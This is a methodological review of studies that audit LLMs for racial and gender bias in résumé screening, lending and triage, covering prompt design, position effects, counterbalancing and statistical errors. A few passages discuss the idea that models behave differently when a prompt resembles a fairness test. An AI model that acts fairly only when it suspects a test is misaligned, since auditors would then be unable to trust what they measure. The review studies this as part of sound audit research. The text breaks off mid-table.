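In another version, the researchers asked the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. With the Meta details, the racial gap fell to about 2 points for Claude, zero for Gemini and 4 for GPT-4o. The researchers describe the bias as eliminated, which is too strong for GPT-4o, since that model favored Black candidates under all four anti-bias statements. The Claude comparison also switches models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

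They then added a selectivity instruction, which told the model that the job had drawn more than 200 applications for 10 interviews and that it should accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The gaps rose to about 8 points for Claude, 7 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap barely changed in points, but its acceptance rate fell from about 80% to 20%, so the gap grew much larger in relative terms. Under one anti-bias statement, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.5, far below the four-fifths line.

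The instruction's wording was more realistic than its effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accepted around 60% of candidates, because a model that sees one résumé at a time can't compare candidates to find the top tenth. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone, so the researchers gave it a looser limit of 20 interviews.

In a separate analysis of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers examined 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the name and pronouns, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing transferable skills, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing a military background and a lack of modern technology experience. Reading the explanations one at a time would not have revealed the gap, so an auditor has to compare decisions.

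#### Why the gaps favored Black and female candidates

Meta's careers page includes a passage about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favor underrepresented groups. Karvonen and Marks deleted that passage and found gaps of similar size. They also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and the software company Palantir.

The deletion is reasonable evidence against the diversity explanation. The other two companies add little to it because General Motors' text tells employees to "be inclusive" and invites diverse views, and Palantir's asks for people with a wide range of backgrounds. Even the edited Meta text kept phrases such as "serve everyone." A cleaner test would use a company description with no such language, or an equally long text about something irrelevant, such as the company's products.

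### Instructions not to discriminate

The four anti-bias statements were a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal; a warning against discriminating in either direction, including in favor of historically disadvantaged groups; a request to check for hidden assumptions and for requirements that might exclude protected groups; and a three-paragraph argument for neutral evaluation. The table shows the racial gap in favor of Black candidates under each statement, for prompts with the Meta details and yes/no answers.

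| Model | Legal reminder | Warning about both directions | Hidden assumptions | Long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |

No statement worked best for every model. The warning about both directions cut Mistral's gap to less than a third of its size under the other statements, but it produced one of Gemini's largest gaps. Under the legal reminder, GPT-4o's racial gap nearly vanished, but the model favored women by 7.9 points. An auditor who tested GPT-4o only for race, and only with that statement, would have judged it unbiased.

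The gaps in each row have a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points, some of it sampling error, so the 3 points assumed in the template calculation are plausible. The study's error bars omit this variation because they combine only the sampling error of the four runs. They show how precisely the researchers measured the average for these four statements, but not how far the gap for a fifth might differ. Treating the four as a sample of possible statements gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 points for Mistral's average gap, which is very wide but still excludes zero.

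Every run included one of the four statements, so the study can't measure the effect of any of them. Without them, the gaps under the Meta prompt might have been larger, smaller or the same. The results support the narrower claim that an instruction that accompanies a near-zero gap in a bare prompt may accompany a large gap in a longer one.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 résumés from a range of industries and asked whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was, and what to pay. They asked each question with a plain prompt as a baseline and with three modified prompts. One asked for reasons, another said that the company valued diversity, equity and inclusion and wanted fair and unbiased evaluation, and the third combined both additions. Neither addition consistently reduced the gender gaps. With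 one of the modified prompts, a version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire candidates overall.

The study appeared in 2026 but grew out of a 2024 thesis, and its models include Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is not evidence about current systems. Its measure of success is also weak. The researchers defined bias as one minus the p-value of a test for a difference between genders, and counted a prompt as successful if that number fell. A p-value does not measure the size of a gap, so a prompt could succeed by this standard without bringing the two groups' hiring rates closer. The percentage-point gap under each prompt, with its margin of error, would have shown whether the prompt brought them closer.

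### Realism against control

The simplest argument for realistic prompts is that employers don't screen applicants with bare ones. A stronger argument is that a bare prompt may make a model unusually careful. A short request to judge a candidate, next to a reminder about discrimination, resembles the fairness exercises that developers use to train and test models, and a model may respond the way it learned to in those exercises. A long prompt full of company values and locations resembles them less. If this explanation is right, a bare prompt measures how a model behaves on fairness tests, and finding no bias is weak evidence of how it would screen applicants.

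Karvonen and Marks report results that fit this argument, but they did not test whether the models treated the bare prompt as a test, a question other researchers took up in 2026. The direction of the gaps also complicates the argument. The gaps ran against the older stereotypes in favor of white men, which one might expect to resurface if context merely made models less careful. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when an answer risks looking biased, which would explain gaps in favor of women. On that account, the models remained cautious about race and gender under the realistic prompt, which may have let that caution go too far. Neither study distinguishes between reduced caution and overcompensation.

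The argument for bare prompts is that extra details could confound the results, which is partly why An, Acquaye and colleagues left out résumés. This is not quite right for a name-swap audit. Both versions of an application come with the same company description, so the description alone cannot make the model treat them differently, and the name is still the cause of the gap. But the auditor can no longer tell which detail made the name matter. Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, the locations and the culture text as one block, so any of the three, or just the added length, could be responsible.

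An auditor who adds realistic details to a prompt can recover most of the experimental control by varying each detail separately. Four details, each present or absent, make 16 prompts, and running every résumé through all 16 shows the effect of each detail and whether some matter only in combination. This is practical with a model but wouldn't be in a field experiment. An employer auditing its own system should use the exact prompt it runs, since its applicants are screened only with that one. A researcher making a claim about a model in general needs many prompts, and still can't cover every employer's. Even the Meta prompt lacked a detailed job description, which almost any real screening prompt would include.

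### What to report

An auditor should publish the full text of every template, including any anti-bias statement, with the gap and the overall selection rate under each. The selection rates let readers see whether a gap widened because the model became stricter. The average gap should come with the standard deviation between templates, after removing the part due to sampling error:

variance between templates ≈ variance of the measured gaps − average squared standard error

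If the result is near zero, the measured differences between templates may be just noise, and adding templates will help little. If it is large, a single average is a poor guide to what any one employer would see.

The auditor should also choose the prompt wording before the run. Suppose a model has no average racial gap, but the gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of 3 points. An auditor who tries ten templates and publishes only the result least favorable to Black applicants will report a gap of about 4.6 points on average, while a vendor who publishes the result closest to zero will usually report less than half a point. Readers could not detect this selection from the published number. Registering the templates and planned comparisons in advance prevents it, and researchers have begun to do so. Young and Matthews describe a replication of name-based audits in hiring,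 lending and medical triage that preregistered 36 comparisons, none of which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

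## Choosing between two candidates, 2025: the effect of being listed first

Most of the 2024 audits showed the model one résumé at a time, so no candidate could benefit from their position in a list. A model may respond to names differently when it has to choose between two candidates, as an employer with two finalists does. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026; preprint May 2025) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time.

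The position effect was about twice as large as the gender gap, when both are measured from the 50% expected of a neutral model. An imbalance in candidate order could therefore have created or hidden the gender gap.

### Thirty thousand choices

Rozado had 13 models write ten résumés and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. He drew names at random from lists of 110 men's first names, 110 women's first names and 110 last names. He gave each model one pair of résumés for each job description, then the same pair with the names swapped. The 30,800 requests produced 30,690 valid choices.

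All 22 models chose women more often than men. Women were also chosen more often in all 70 professions, although the gap for carpenters was not significant. The preference tended to be stronger in professions that employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48. When Rozado added a line to each résumé stating the candidate's gender, the share of choices that went to women rose to 58.9%. In another run, he put pronouns such as "she/her" after one of the two names, and the models chose that candidate 53.0% of the time.

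The models gave long answers, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the chosen candidate's name from each one. Rozado checked some of these extractions by hand but gives no error rate. If an answer was vague, GPT-4o-mini's own preferences could have affected which name it extracted. Requiring each model to end its answer with the chosen name alone would have removed most of that risk.

### How counterbalancing works

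Swapping the names while the résumés stay in place balances résumé quality and position across genders. Suppose résumé X comes first with a woman's name and résumé Y comes second with a man's. After the swap, X has the man's name and Y has the woman's. Each gender has then had each résumé and each position once, so neither a better résumé nor a better position can favor women overall.

Because the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the two published averages are enough to work out how often each candidate won.

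| | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman listed first | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Man listed first | 43.4% | 56.6% |

Over the two rows, the women's share averages 56.9% and the first candidate's share 63.5%. Being listed first instead of second raises either candidate's chances by 27 percentage points. Having a woman's name instead of a man's raises them by 13.8 points in either position.

Without counterbalancing, the position effect would leak into the gender gap. If women were listed first in 60% of prompts and the models ignored gender, the women's share would be

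0.6 × 63.5% + 0.4 × 36.5% = 52.7%

If women were listed first more often than men, an auditor could report a preference for women that came entirely from the order. Women would have to come first in about 76% of prompts for order alone to produce the 56.9% share. In the actual study, the 110 missing answers could have shifted women's share by at most 0.05 percentage points by unbalancing the order.

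Two presentations are enough to measure the gender gap, but each résumé keeps the same position in both. If the model chooses X both times, the auditor cannot tell whether X's content or its first position led to the choice. Rozado's position figure is still sound on average, because the better résumé should come first about half the time across thousands of randomly drawn pairs. To separate the effects of content and position for a single pair, the auditor needs four presentations, showing each order of the résumés with each assignment of the names.

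### Candidate A and Candidate B

Replacing names with labels can introduce another bias. When Rozado replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B," the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time. He had balanced the positions, so this was a preference for the label. Twelve models significantly favored A and two favored B. Because every man was Candidate A, counting these choices by gender would have shown a 4.6-point gap in favor of men, even though the résumés gave no sign of gender.

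He then alternated the labels so that each hidden gender was Candidate A equally often, and every model went back to choosing the two genders at equal rates. This is a placebo comparison, a test with no real group difference, and the result suggests that the résumés and the counting did not create the gender gap. It can't show whether the men's and women's names differed in some other way, such as how common or old-fashioned they were.

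A stricter placebo would compare two sets of men's names. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary ran similar same-gender comparisons in *Fragile preferences*, using only common names that they expected to signal a white American. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials (64%). Such preferences for particular names should largely average out over Rozado's 110 names per gender.

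### Checking the statistics

Rozado reports a z-score of 33.99 for the gender gap, where 1.96 is enough for significance at the 0.05 level. His test treats the women's share and the men's share as results from two independent samples. But each choice of a woman is also a choice against a man, so the men's 43.1% adds no information to the women's 56.9%. The test for a single share gives

z = (0.569 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 30,690) ≈ 24

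The two-sample test inflates the z-score by a factor of √2. Rozado's confidence interval for the odds of choosing a woman, 1.29 to 1.35, implies a z-score of about 24.

The error does not change the overall conclusion, but it matters for results near the significance threshold. A reported z-score of 1.96 should be 1.39, which chance alone would reach or exceed about 17% of the time instead of 5%. With about 1,400 choices per model, and before any correction for multiple tests, the two-sample test would count a share of 51.9% as significant, but the correct test requires 52.6%. The average share was only 52.3%, so the count of 12 models that favored Candidate A is doubtful.

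Even the single-share test assumes that all the choices are independent. The name swap violates this assumption, but harmlessly. A model that picks the same résumé both times must pick one woman and one man, so the total varies less than it would with independent choices. A better test would compare the number of pairs in which the woman won both times with the number in which the man did.

Repeated résumés can have the opposite effect. The pairs came from a pool of ten résumés per profession, according to Rozado's own summary, *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). If a woman's name happened to help more on some of those résumés, that effect would recur in many choices. With about 438 choices per profession, a correlation of 0.01 between choices within a profession would make the variance 5.4 times as large and reduce the z-score from 24 to about 10. A correlation of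 0.05 would reduce it to about 5. The overall preference for women would remain clear, but the result for a single profession or model could easily lose statistical significance.

### What counterbalancing cannot recover

A model that always picks the first candidate will choose women exactly 50% of the time in an audit that lists the woman first in half the pairs, even if it would favor men's or women's names when order had no effect. Counterbalancing the order keeps position from creating a false gender gap, but it can't reveal a preference that the position effect completely overrides.

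As in ranked lists, a strong position effect dilutes the preferences that decide other choices. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether models prefer text written by other models, gives an example in which position decides 80% of choices, so a 90% preference in the other 20% appears as only 58% overall. In Rozado's data, the first-listed candidate was chosen 63.5% of the time, which means that position decided about 27% of the choices. Women would then have won about 59.5% of the rest. This estimate treats the 22 models as one, and a stronger position effect in any one model would hide more of that model's preference.

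Yin, Vardi and Choudhary provide a much starker case. They wrote résumés at four levels of quality for four professions, then tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on pairs from the same level. When comparing a man with a woman, they tested both orders and both ways of assigning the names to the résumés. The table also gives the highest share of choices that could have gone to women under each position effect, assuming that every choice against the favored position went to a woman.

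| Model | Résumé quality | First candidate chosen | Women's highest possible share | Women's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Best | 99% | 51% | 51% |
| | Good | 23% | 73% | 67% |
| | Mediocre | 4% | 54% | 54% |
| | Weak | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Best | 55% | 95% | 71% |
| | Good | 16% | 66% | 63% |
| | Mediocre | 1% | 51% | 51% |
| | Weak | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | Best | 84% | 66% | 60% |
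| | Good | 79% | 71% | 68% |
| | Mediocre | 15% | 65% | 64% |
| | Weak | 1% | 51% | 51% |

The actual share equals the maximum in six of the 12 rows and comes close in several others. When the résumés were weak, the models nearly always chose the second candidate, so the names had almost no chance to affect the choice. The last column is therefore little evidence that the models treat men and women alike when the résumés are weak. An auditor should report the position effect next to every balanced gap, especially a gap near zero.

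### When first place is a disadvantage

The table also shows that the favored position depends on the candidates' quality. GPT-4o-mini almost always chose the first of two excellent candidates and the second of two weak ones. Llama favored the first candidate at the top two quality levels and the second at the bottom two. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary suggest, but did not test, that a model may compare each option with some internal standard, overrating the first option if it is above the standard and underrating it if it is below.

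They also picked pairs in which neither résumé consistently beat the other, so the order could affect the choice more. This may be one reason their position effects are so much larger than Rozado's. The direction of the effect also varies. In a 2026 audit, strong résumés gained from being listed second.

Because the direction of the position effect can change with candidate quality, an auditor needs to balance the order within each level of quality, not just across the whole audit. The same applies to any other subgroup whose results are reported separately. For example, suppose an audit of GPT-4o-mini uses equal numbers of excellent and weak pairs, and always lists the woman first in the excellent pairs and second in the weak ones. Women come first in exactly half the prompts, but position alone would make them win almost every time.

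Showing a list of three résumés forward and then backward balances the first and last places, but the same candidate stays in the middle. This matters because GPT-4o-mini chose the middle résumé between 82% and 92% of the time at three of the four quality levels. An auditor can balance all three places by rotating the list, or by using all six orders as Yin, Vardi and Choudhary did.

Newer models still have position effects, at least outside hiring. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small effects, but GPT-5-mini favored the first-listed option by 15.8 points in an open format and the last-listed option by 23.3 points in a yes/no format. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 consistently favored earlier items, but the size of the effect varied at least fivefold with the test conditions. Rozado (2026) also found an order effect in a follow-up hiring report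 for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. A correction that works for one model and prompt may therefore fail for another, so auditors need to measure the effect for each combination.

### Indifference or a hidden preference

A model might pick the first candidate because it has no preference between the two and has to name one. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences of language models, supports this reading. Its statistical models predicted new choices better when they averaged over both orders and treated a choice that flipped with the order as a 50–50 preference. If so, the 50% in a balanced audit fairly describes a model with no preference between the candidates.

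Yin, Vardi and Choudhary argue that a model can prefer one candidate even when its choice changes with the order. Suppose a model values candidate A at 5 and candidate B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whoever is listed first. With no randomness, whoever is listed first wins, so the model looks indifferent. If the first candidate's value also varies at random by up to 0.4 in either direction, A wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, and B wins 87.5% of the time when listed first. Averaged over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

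To look for such preferences, the researchers added randomness by raising the temperature from 0 to 1 and compared each of 12 résumé pairs 600 times. Five pairs showed a significant preference, and four of the five would remain significant after correction for 12 tests. In the clearest case, Llama chose one résumé 66% of the time. So the order sometimes led a model to choose the candidate it chose less often overall.

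This remedy has limits, because GPT-4o-mini chose the second of two weak candidates every time, even at a temperature of 1. If a model's probabilities for each answer are available, an auditor can check them for differences too small to change the choice. Valkanova and Yordanov used such probabilities from GPT-3.5 to study how a third candidate affects hiring.

### Adding a candidate nobody should hire

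In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose candidates for six jobs. In their nursing example, one candidate has three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while a rival has the reverse. The prompt describes the two skills as equally important. They then added a decoy with two years in decision-making and five in patient care, who has less experience than the first candidate in both skills but more than the rival in patient care.

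Adding the decoy raised the first candidate's chances, even though a candidate who is worse in every respect should not make the better one more likely to win. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and have found it in human recruiters. It appeared in both models for every job, except for mechanical engineers with GPT-4. The researchers averaged over all six orders of the candidates, so the position effect can't explain it. Warning the models about the effect in the prompt did not reliably reduce it, but six jobs are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

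The effect could also distort a gender audit. When Valkanova and Yordanov signaled gender with "his" and "her," GPT-3.5 generally favored the better candidate more only if the decoy had the same gender. In a list of three women and one man, only a woman can benefit from a weaker candidate of the same gender. Shuffling the list doesn't fix this. The auditor has to include equal numbers from each group and assign the names to the résumés at random, as Bloomberg did with one name from each of eight groups. Valkanova and Yordanov used short descriptions of candidates with two qualifications, so the effect may be different with full résumés.

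### Why pairs showed more than scores

Rozado argues that a model is more likely to show bias when it compares candidates than when it sees them separately. To check, he had the models score the same résumés one at a time from 1 to 10. Women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61, a gap of 0.09 standard deviations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites his work as evidence that "pro-female scoring patterns" are widespread, but the scores are the weakest part of his evidence.

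The test on all the scores gave a t-statistic of 16.14, but none of the 22 models had a significant gap on its own. Combining 22 equally large samples can raise the t-statistic to at most √22, or about 4.7, times the typical value for one model, so 16.14 implies a typical value of at least 3.4, which would be clearly significant. Unless the tests used different data, at least one of these results is wrong.

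If the gap of 0.09 is right, a simple model can predict how often women should win a comparison. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve, and the candidate with the higher score always wins. The chance that a randomly drawn woman beats a randomly drawn man is

Φ(0.09 / √2) ≈ 52.5%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. The published t-statistic suggests that Rozado may have standardized the gap by the spread of the differences between paired scores, in which case the prediction is about 53.7%. Both figures are well short of 56.9%.

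Part of the shortfall could come from coarse scores, which can hide a small preference that could still decide a forced choice. The scoring prompt allowed decimals, but models tend to reuse a few values. Suppose each résumé gets the same score under both names 70% of the time, and the two scores otherwise differ by half a point. An average gap of 0.04 points then means that the woman scores higher in 19% of cases and the man in 11%. In a forced choice, the model also has to pick a winner in the 70% that tied. If women won about 54% of those ties, their overall share would reach 56.9%.

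The instructions differed too. The prompt for comparing two candidates included a job description, but the scoring prompt referred only to suitability for "a professional role." The preference for women varied with the profession, so leaving out the job description may have weakened it.

Comparing two candidates may also change how a model evaluates them. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, tested this without names. He wrote 200 pairs of candidate descriptions that used the same six adjectives, three positive and three negative, in different orders. When GPT-4o had to choose between the two candidates, it picked the one whose positive traits came first 65.5% of the time and the other candidate 31% of the time. When it scored them separately from 1 to 5, they tied in 67.5% of pairs, but the candidate whose negative traits came first scored higher in 23% and lower in 9.5%. Ties alone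 can't explain the difference between the two methods, because the preference also reversed.

Pairwise comparison alone would have missed a strong effect in Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model chose the two kinds of candidate equally often in pairs, but when it scored them separately, it rated the candidate whose negative traits were listed first higher in 59% of pairs and lower in 1.5%.

Wen and colleagues used both scoring and ranking in their 2025 benchmark, which changed names and other signs of identity on real résumés. For race, each ranking ordered five résumés, one per group, from 1 (best) to 5, so a neutral model would give every group an average rank of 3.

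| Model | Highest average score | Lowest average score | Best average rank | Worst average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Asian, 4.44 | Native American, 4.14 | Black, 2.6 | Native American, 3.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Hispanic and Native American, 4.43 | Asian, 4.38 | Black, 1.7 | Native American, 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | White, 4.44 | Black, 4.40 | White, 2.4 | Native American, 3.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | White, 4.36 | Native American, 4.29 | White, 2.0 | Native American, 3.7 |
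| Llama 3.3 70B | Native American, 4.50 | Asian, 4.40 | Asian, 2.6 | Native American, 3.4 |

Llama ranked its highest-scoring group last and its lowest-scoring group first. GPT-4o-mini's scores differed by only 0.05 points, but its average ranks differed by 2.6 places. On their face, these results suggest that the format matters a great deal.

But the order in which candidates were listed may have affected the rankings. The description of the method doesn't mention shuffling or rotating the candidates, and a fixed order could by itself lead all five models to rank the same group last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average rank for men in two-person lists was 1.11, which means it put the man first about 89% of the time. In Rozado's counterbalanced audit, however, every model favored women, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gender results for GPT-4o also contain an error, since its average ranks of 1.50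 for men and 1.15 for women add up to 2.65 instead of 3.

A fair test of the answer format would change only the kind of answer requested and keep the résumés, names, job description and order controls the same. It would also need a version of the pairwise question that allows ties. Researchers tried such a version in 2026.

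## Comparing question formats directly, 2026

Rozado used different prompts for scoring candidates and for choosing between them, so his results cannot show how much the format mattered. Comparing audits is even less informative, because most differed in models, names, résumés and format at once. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave the same models the same kind of material in several formats. The study is a preprint about charity rather than hiring.

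Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. He combined them with names from eight groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white men and women) to make 600 requests. Fourteen models rated the requests one at a time, giving each a priority from 1 to 5. They also ranked lists of two to five requests and divided $10,000 among the people in each list.

| Compared with white claimants | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
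|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 higher | no clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 higher | 0.044 lower, not significant |
| Asian | 0.05 higher | 0.067 lower |

The effect clearly reversed only for Asian claimants. Black claimants gained the most in the ratings but lost nothing in the rankings. The effects are very small, since a loss of 0.067 positions is one place in every 15 lists.

Lukk argues that differences in design explain why earlier audits disagreed, but the switch from rating to ranking can explain only part of the disagreement. He lists six audits that showed the model one candidate at a time, including those by Gaebler and colleagues and by Armstrong and colleagues. Two found gaps favoring women or minorities, and four found gaps against those groups. None of the six asked for a ranking, so something else must explain why their results differed.

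His comparison also changes two things at once. The models rated candidates one at a time but ranked them side by side, so the reversal could come from the switch from rating to ranking or from seeing the candidates together. Asking the models to rate each candidate in a list separately would have distinguished these explanations.

Some lists were transparent, with appeals that were identical except for the names. In the disguised lists, each person also had a different story, and Lukk rotated the names so that every race had every story equally often. The median model split the money equally in all the transparent lists that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between white claimants and the other groups grew from $36 in the transparent lists to $121 in the disguised ones.

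Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate disparities. The dollar figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction. Random variation therefore raises the average instead of canceling out, and it is much larger when a model doesn't split the money equally. The benchmark has no placebo lists, with different stories but no difference in race, which would have shown how large a gap to expect from a model with no racial preference.

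He suggests that the models may have split the money equally because they recognized a test, because the prompt resembled the bias tests in their training, or because they correctly treated identical needs alike. He points out that they rarely split it equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the hardship. But the cause of a hardship can be a reason to give someone more, so a better comparison would vary something as irrelevant as the name.

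### The same applications in three formats

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made that comparison and added a placebo. Their September 2026 preprint tests whether the reversal that Lukk found also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. (It is evidently the preregistered replication that Young and Matthews describe.)

They took 12 nameless profiles in each field from the public set of *AgentFairBench* and paired each with the 40 full names from the charity study, five for each combination of race and gender, making 480 applications per field. Five models (Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated each application from 1 to 5 and, in a separate request, gave a yes or no decision on it. The models also ranked applications in lists of four, with ties allowed. Including the side experiments, there were 40,726 requests.

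The ranking format used four kinds of list.

| Applications in the list | Names in the list | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | One per race | Transparent test |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighborhood | All from one group | Response to an irrelevant detail |
| Four levels of quality | One per race | Disguised test |
| Four levels of quality | All from one group | Placebo |

In the disguised lists, race must not correlate with quality or position. Vohra and Ravikiran arranged this with Graeco-Latin squares, grids that balance two properties against each other and against position. The example below follows Lukk's grid, with quality levels in place of his stories.

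| List | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, level 1 | Black, level 2 | Hispanic, level 3 | Asian, level 4 |
| 2 | Black, level 3 | White, level 4 | Asian, level 1 | Hispanic, level 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, level 4 | Asian, level 3 | White, level 2 | Black, level 1 |
| 4 | Asian, level 2 | Hispanic, level 1 | Black, level 4 | White, level 3 |

Across the four lists, each race appears once in every position and once at every quality level. A model that ranks only by quality, or only by position, therefore gives every race an average rank of 2.5. The four lists together allow a comparison of races, though no single list looks like one.

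For the placebo, the researchers divided names from a single group into four arbitrary sets and treated the sets as if they were races. Any gap between the sets is a false alarm. The paper doesn't report how large those gaps were.

Varying the quality of the applications can hide a model's preference among names, much as a strong position effect can. If the four applications are far apart in quality, the model will put them in the same order whatever the names. The rankings are therefore better evidence about applicants who clearly differ than about close calls.

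### What the 36 comparisons found

Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test, which was whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. The gap did not reverse, and it differed between the two formats by 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17).

They had also planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women's names against men's, in each field and format. If names made no difference, 36 tests at the 0.05 level would still produce about two significant results on average, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after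 the correction.

Coming first in a disguised list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or one place in every nine lists. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest race or gender gap in the rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran call position the largest effect they measured, but the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so position may not matter more than names.

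### How small a gap the study could rule out

The results were null, but the one from the original hiring rankings is weak evidence on its own. The minimum detectable effect in those rankings was 0.25 positions, almost four times the 0.067 that Lukk had reported. With a standard error of 0.09, the study had only about a 12% chance of detecting a gap of 0.067.

To check the sensitivity of their analysis, Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of known size in the triage rankings and tried to recover them.

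| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger gaps but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero, and the disputed gap is closer in size to the smaller ones. Planting a gap in the rankings also tests only the analysis, not whether a model's preference would have changed the rankings.

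The strongest evidence comes from an equivalence test, which, unlike a non-significant result, can show that a gap is small. The auditor sets a margin in advance and checks whether the data rule out gaps that large in either direction. The data do so if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

For the hiring rankings, the margin was the published 0.067 positions. After seeing the first estimate, the researchers added 600 disguised lists to the original 150 and gave them all to each model. Across the 750 lists, Black names ranked 0.008 positions better than white names, with a standard error of 0.027. The 90% interval is

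0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or about −0.036 to 0.052

which lies inside the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that any ranking penalty in hiring is below 0.052 positions. In fact, 0.052 is the limit on an advantage for Black names, and the limit on a penalty is tighter, at about 0.036.

Adding data after seeing a result can bias a test, because a researcher may stop adding data once the result looks right. The researchers disclosed the addition, and the new lists pass the test on their own, with a gap of 0.005 and a 90% interval from about −0.045 to 0.055.

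This conclusion applies only to hiring. In lending and triage, the minimum detectable effects were 0.13 and 0.23 positions, so the study could have missed a penalty of the published size. The test also used Black names, although the margin of 0.067 came from results for Asian names and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran report no equally precise test for Asian names, so the reversal that prompted their study remains possible in hiring.

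Vohra and Ravikiran also gave the original charity appeals to their five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions lower than white ones, and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher. Both results match the direction of the original findings, but their intervals include zero. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that something in the charity materials produces the reversal, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the reversal occurs in these newer models.

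### A small advantage in the ratings

The ratings could also mean that the models slightly favor Black applicants. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. Four of the five models rated Black names higher on average. The equivalence test ruled out a gap as large as the 0.090 points in the charity study, but it did not rule out a smaller one.

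The lending result is stronger, with Black names scoring 0.045 points higher (interval 0.016 to 0.074), which implies a p-value of about 0.002. That would be clearly significant by itself, but it narrowly misses the correction's threshold for a single result. In triage, the gap was 0.003 points. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a small, consistent advantage would fit their data, and describe the hiring gap as below the correction threshold rather than as zero.

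An advantage of this size would rarely change who gets an interview. A gap of 0.047 points means the differences in pass rates at the four possible cut-offs add up to 4.7 percentage points. In the yes/no format, the models accepted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, or about one decision in 600. Similarly, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), another preprint on hiring, reports that a model may change a résumé's score without changing its recommendation. But a name can change a yes/no decision only when the application is near the model's threshold, and with 12 hiring profiles, few applications may have been near it.

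Most of the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. When the researchers turned reasoning on for two of them, the hiring gap in favor of Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. Both figures are uncertain enough that the drop could be due to chance.

### Six groups against two runs

*AgentFairBench*, a June 2026 preprint since revised, provides some further evidence of a small gap and a warning about how to measure one. The authors gave each profile six names, one for each combination of three races and two genders. In an early draft, they compared the difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two scores for an identical application, which measures the randomness in the model's answers. The first difference was about 2.4 times the second, and they took this as a sign of substantial disparity.

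However, the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. If scores vary randomly along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected difference is 2.53σ for six scores and 1.13σ for two. The ratio is 2.25 even without bias, so chance accounts for nearly all of the 2.4. The ratio grows with the number of groups.

| Groups | Spread among the groups, relative to two runs, with no bias |
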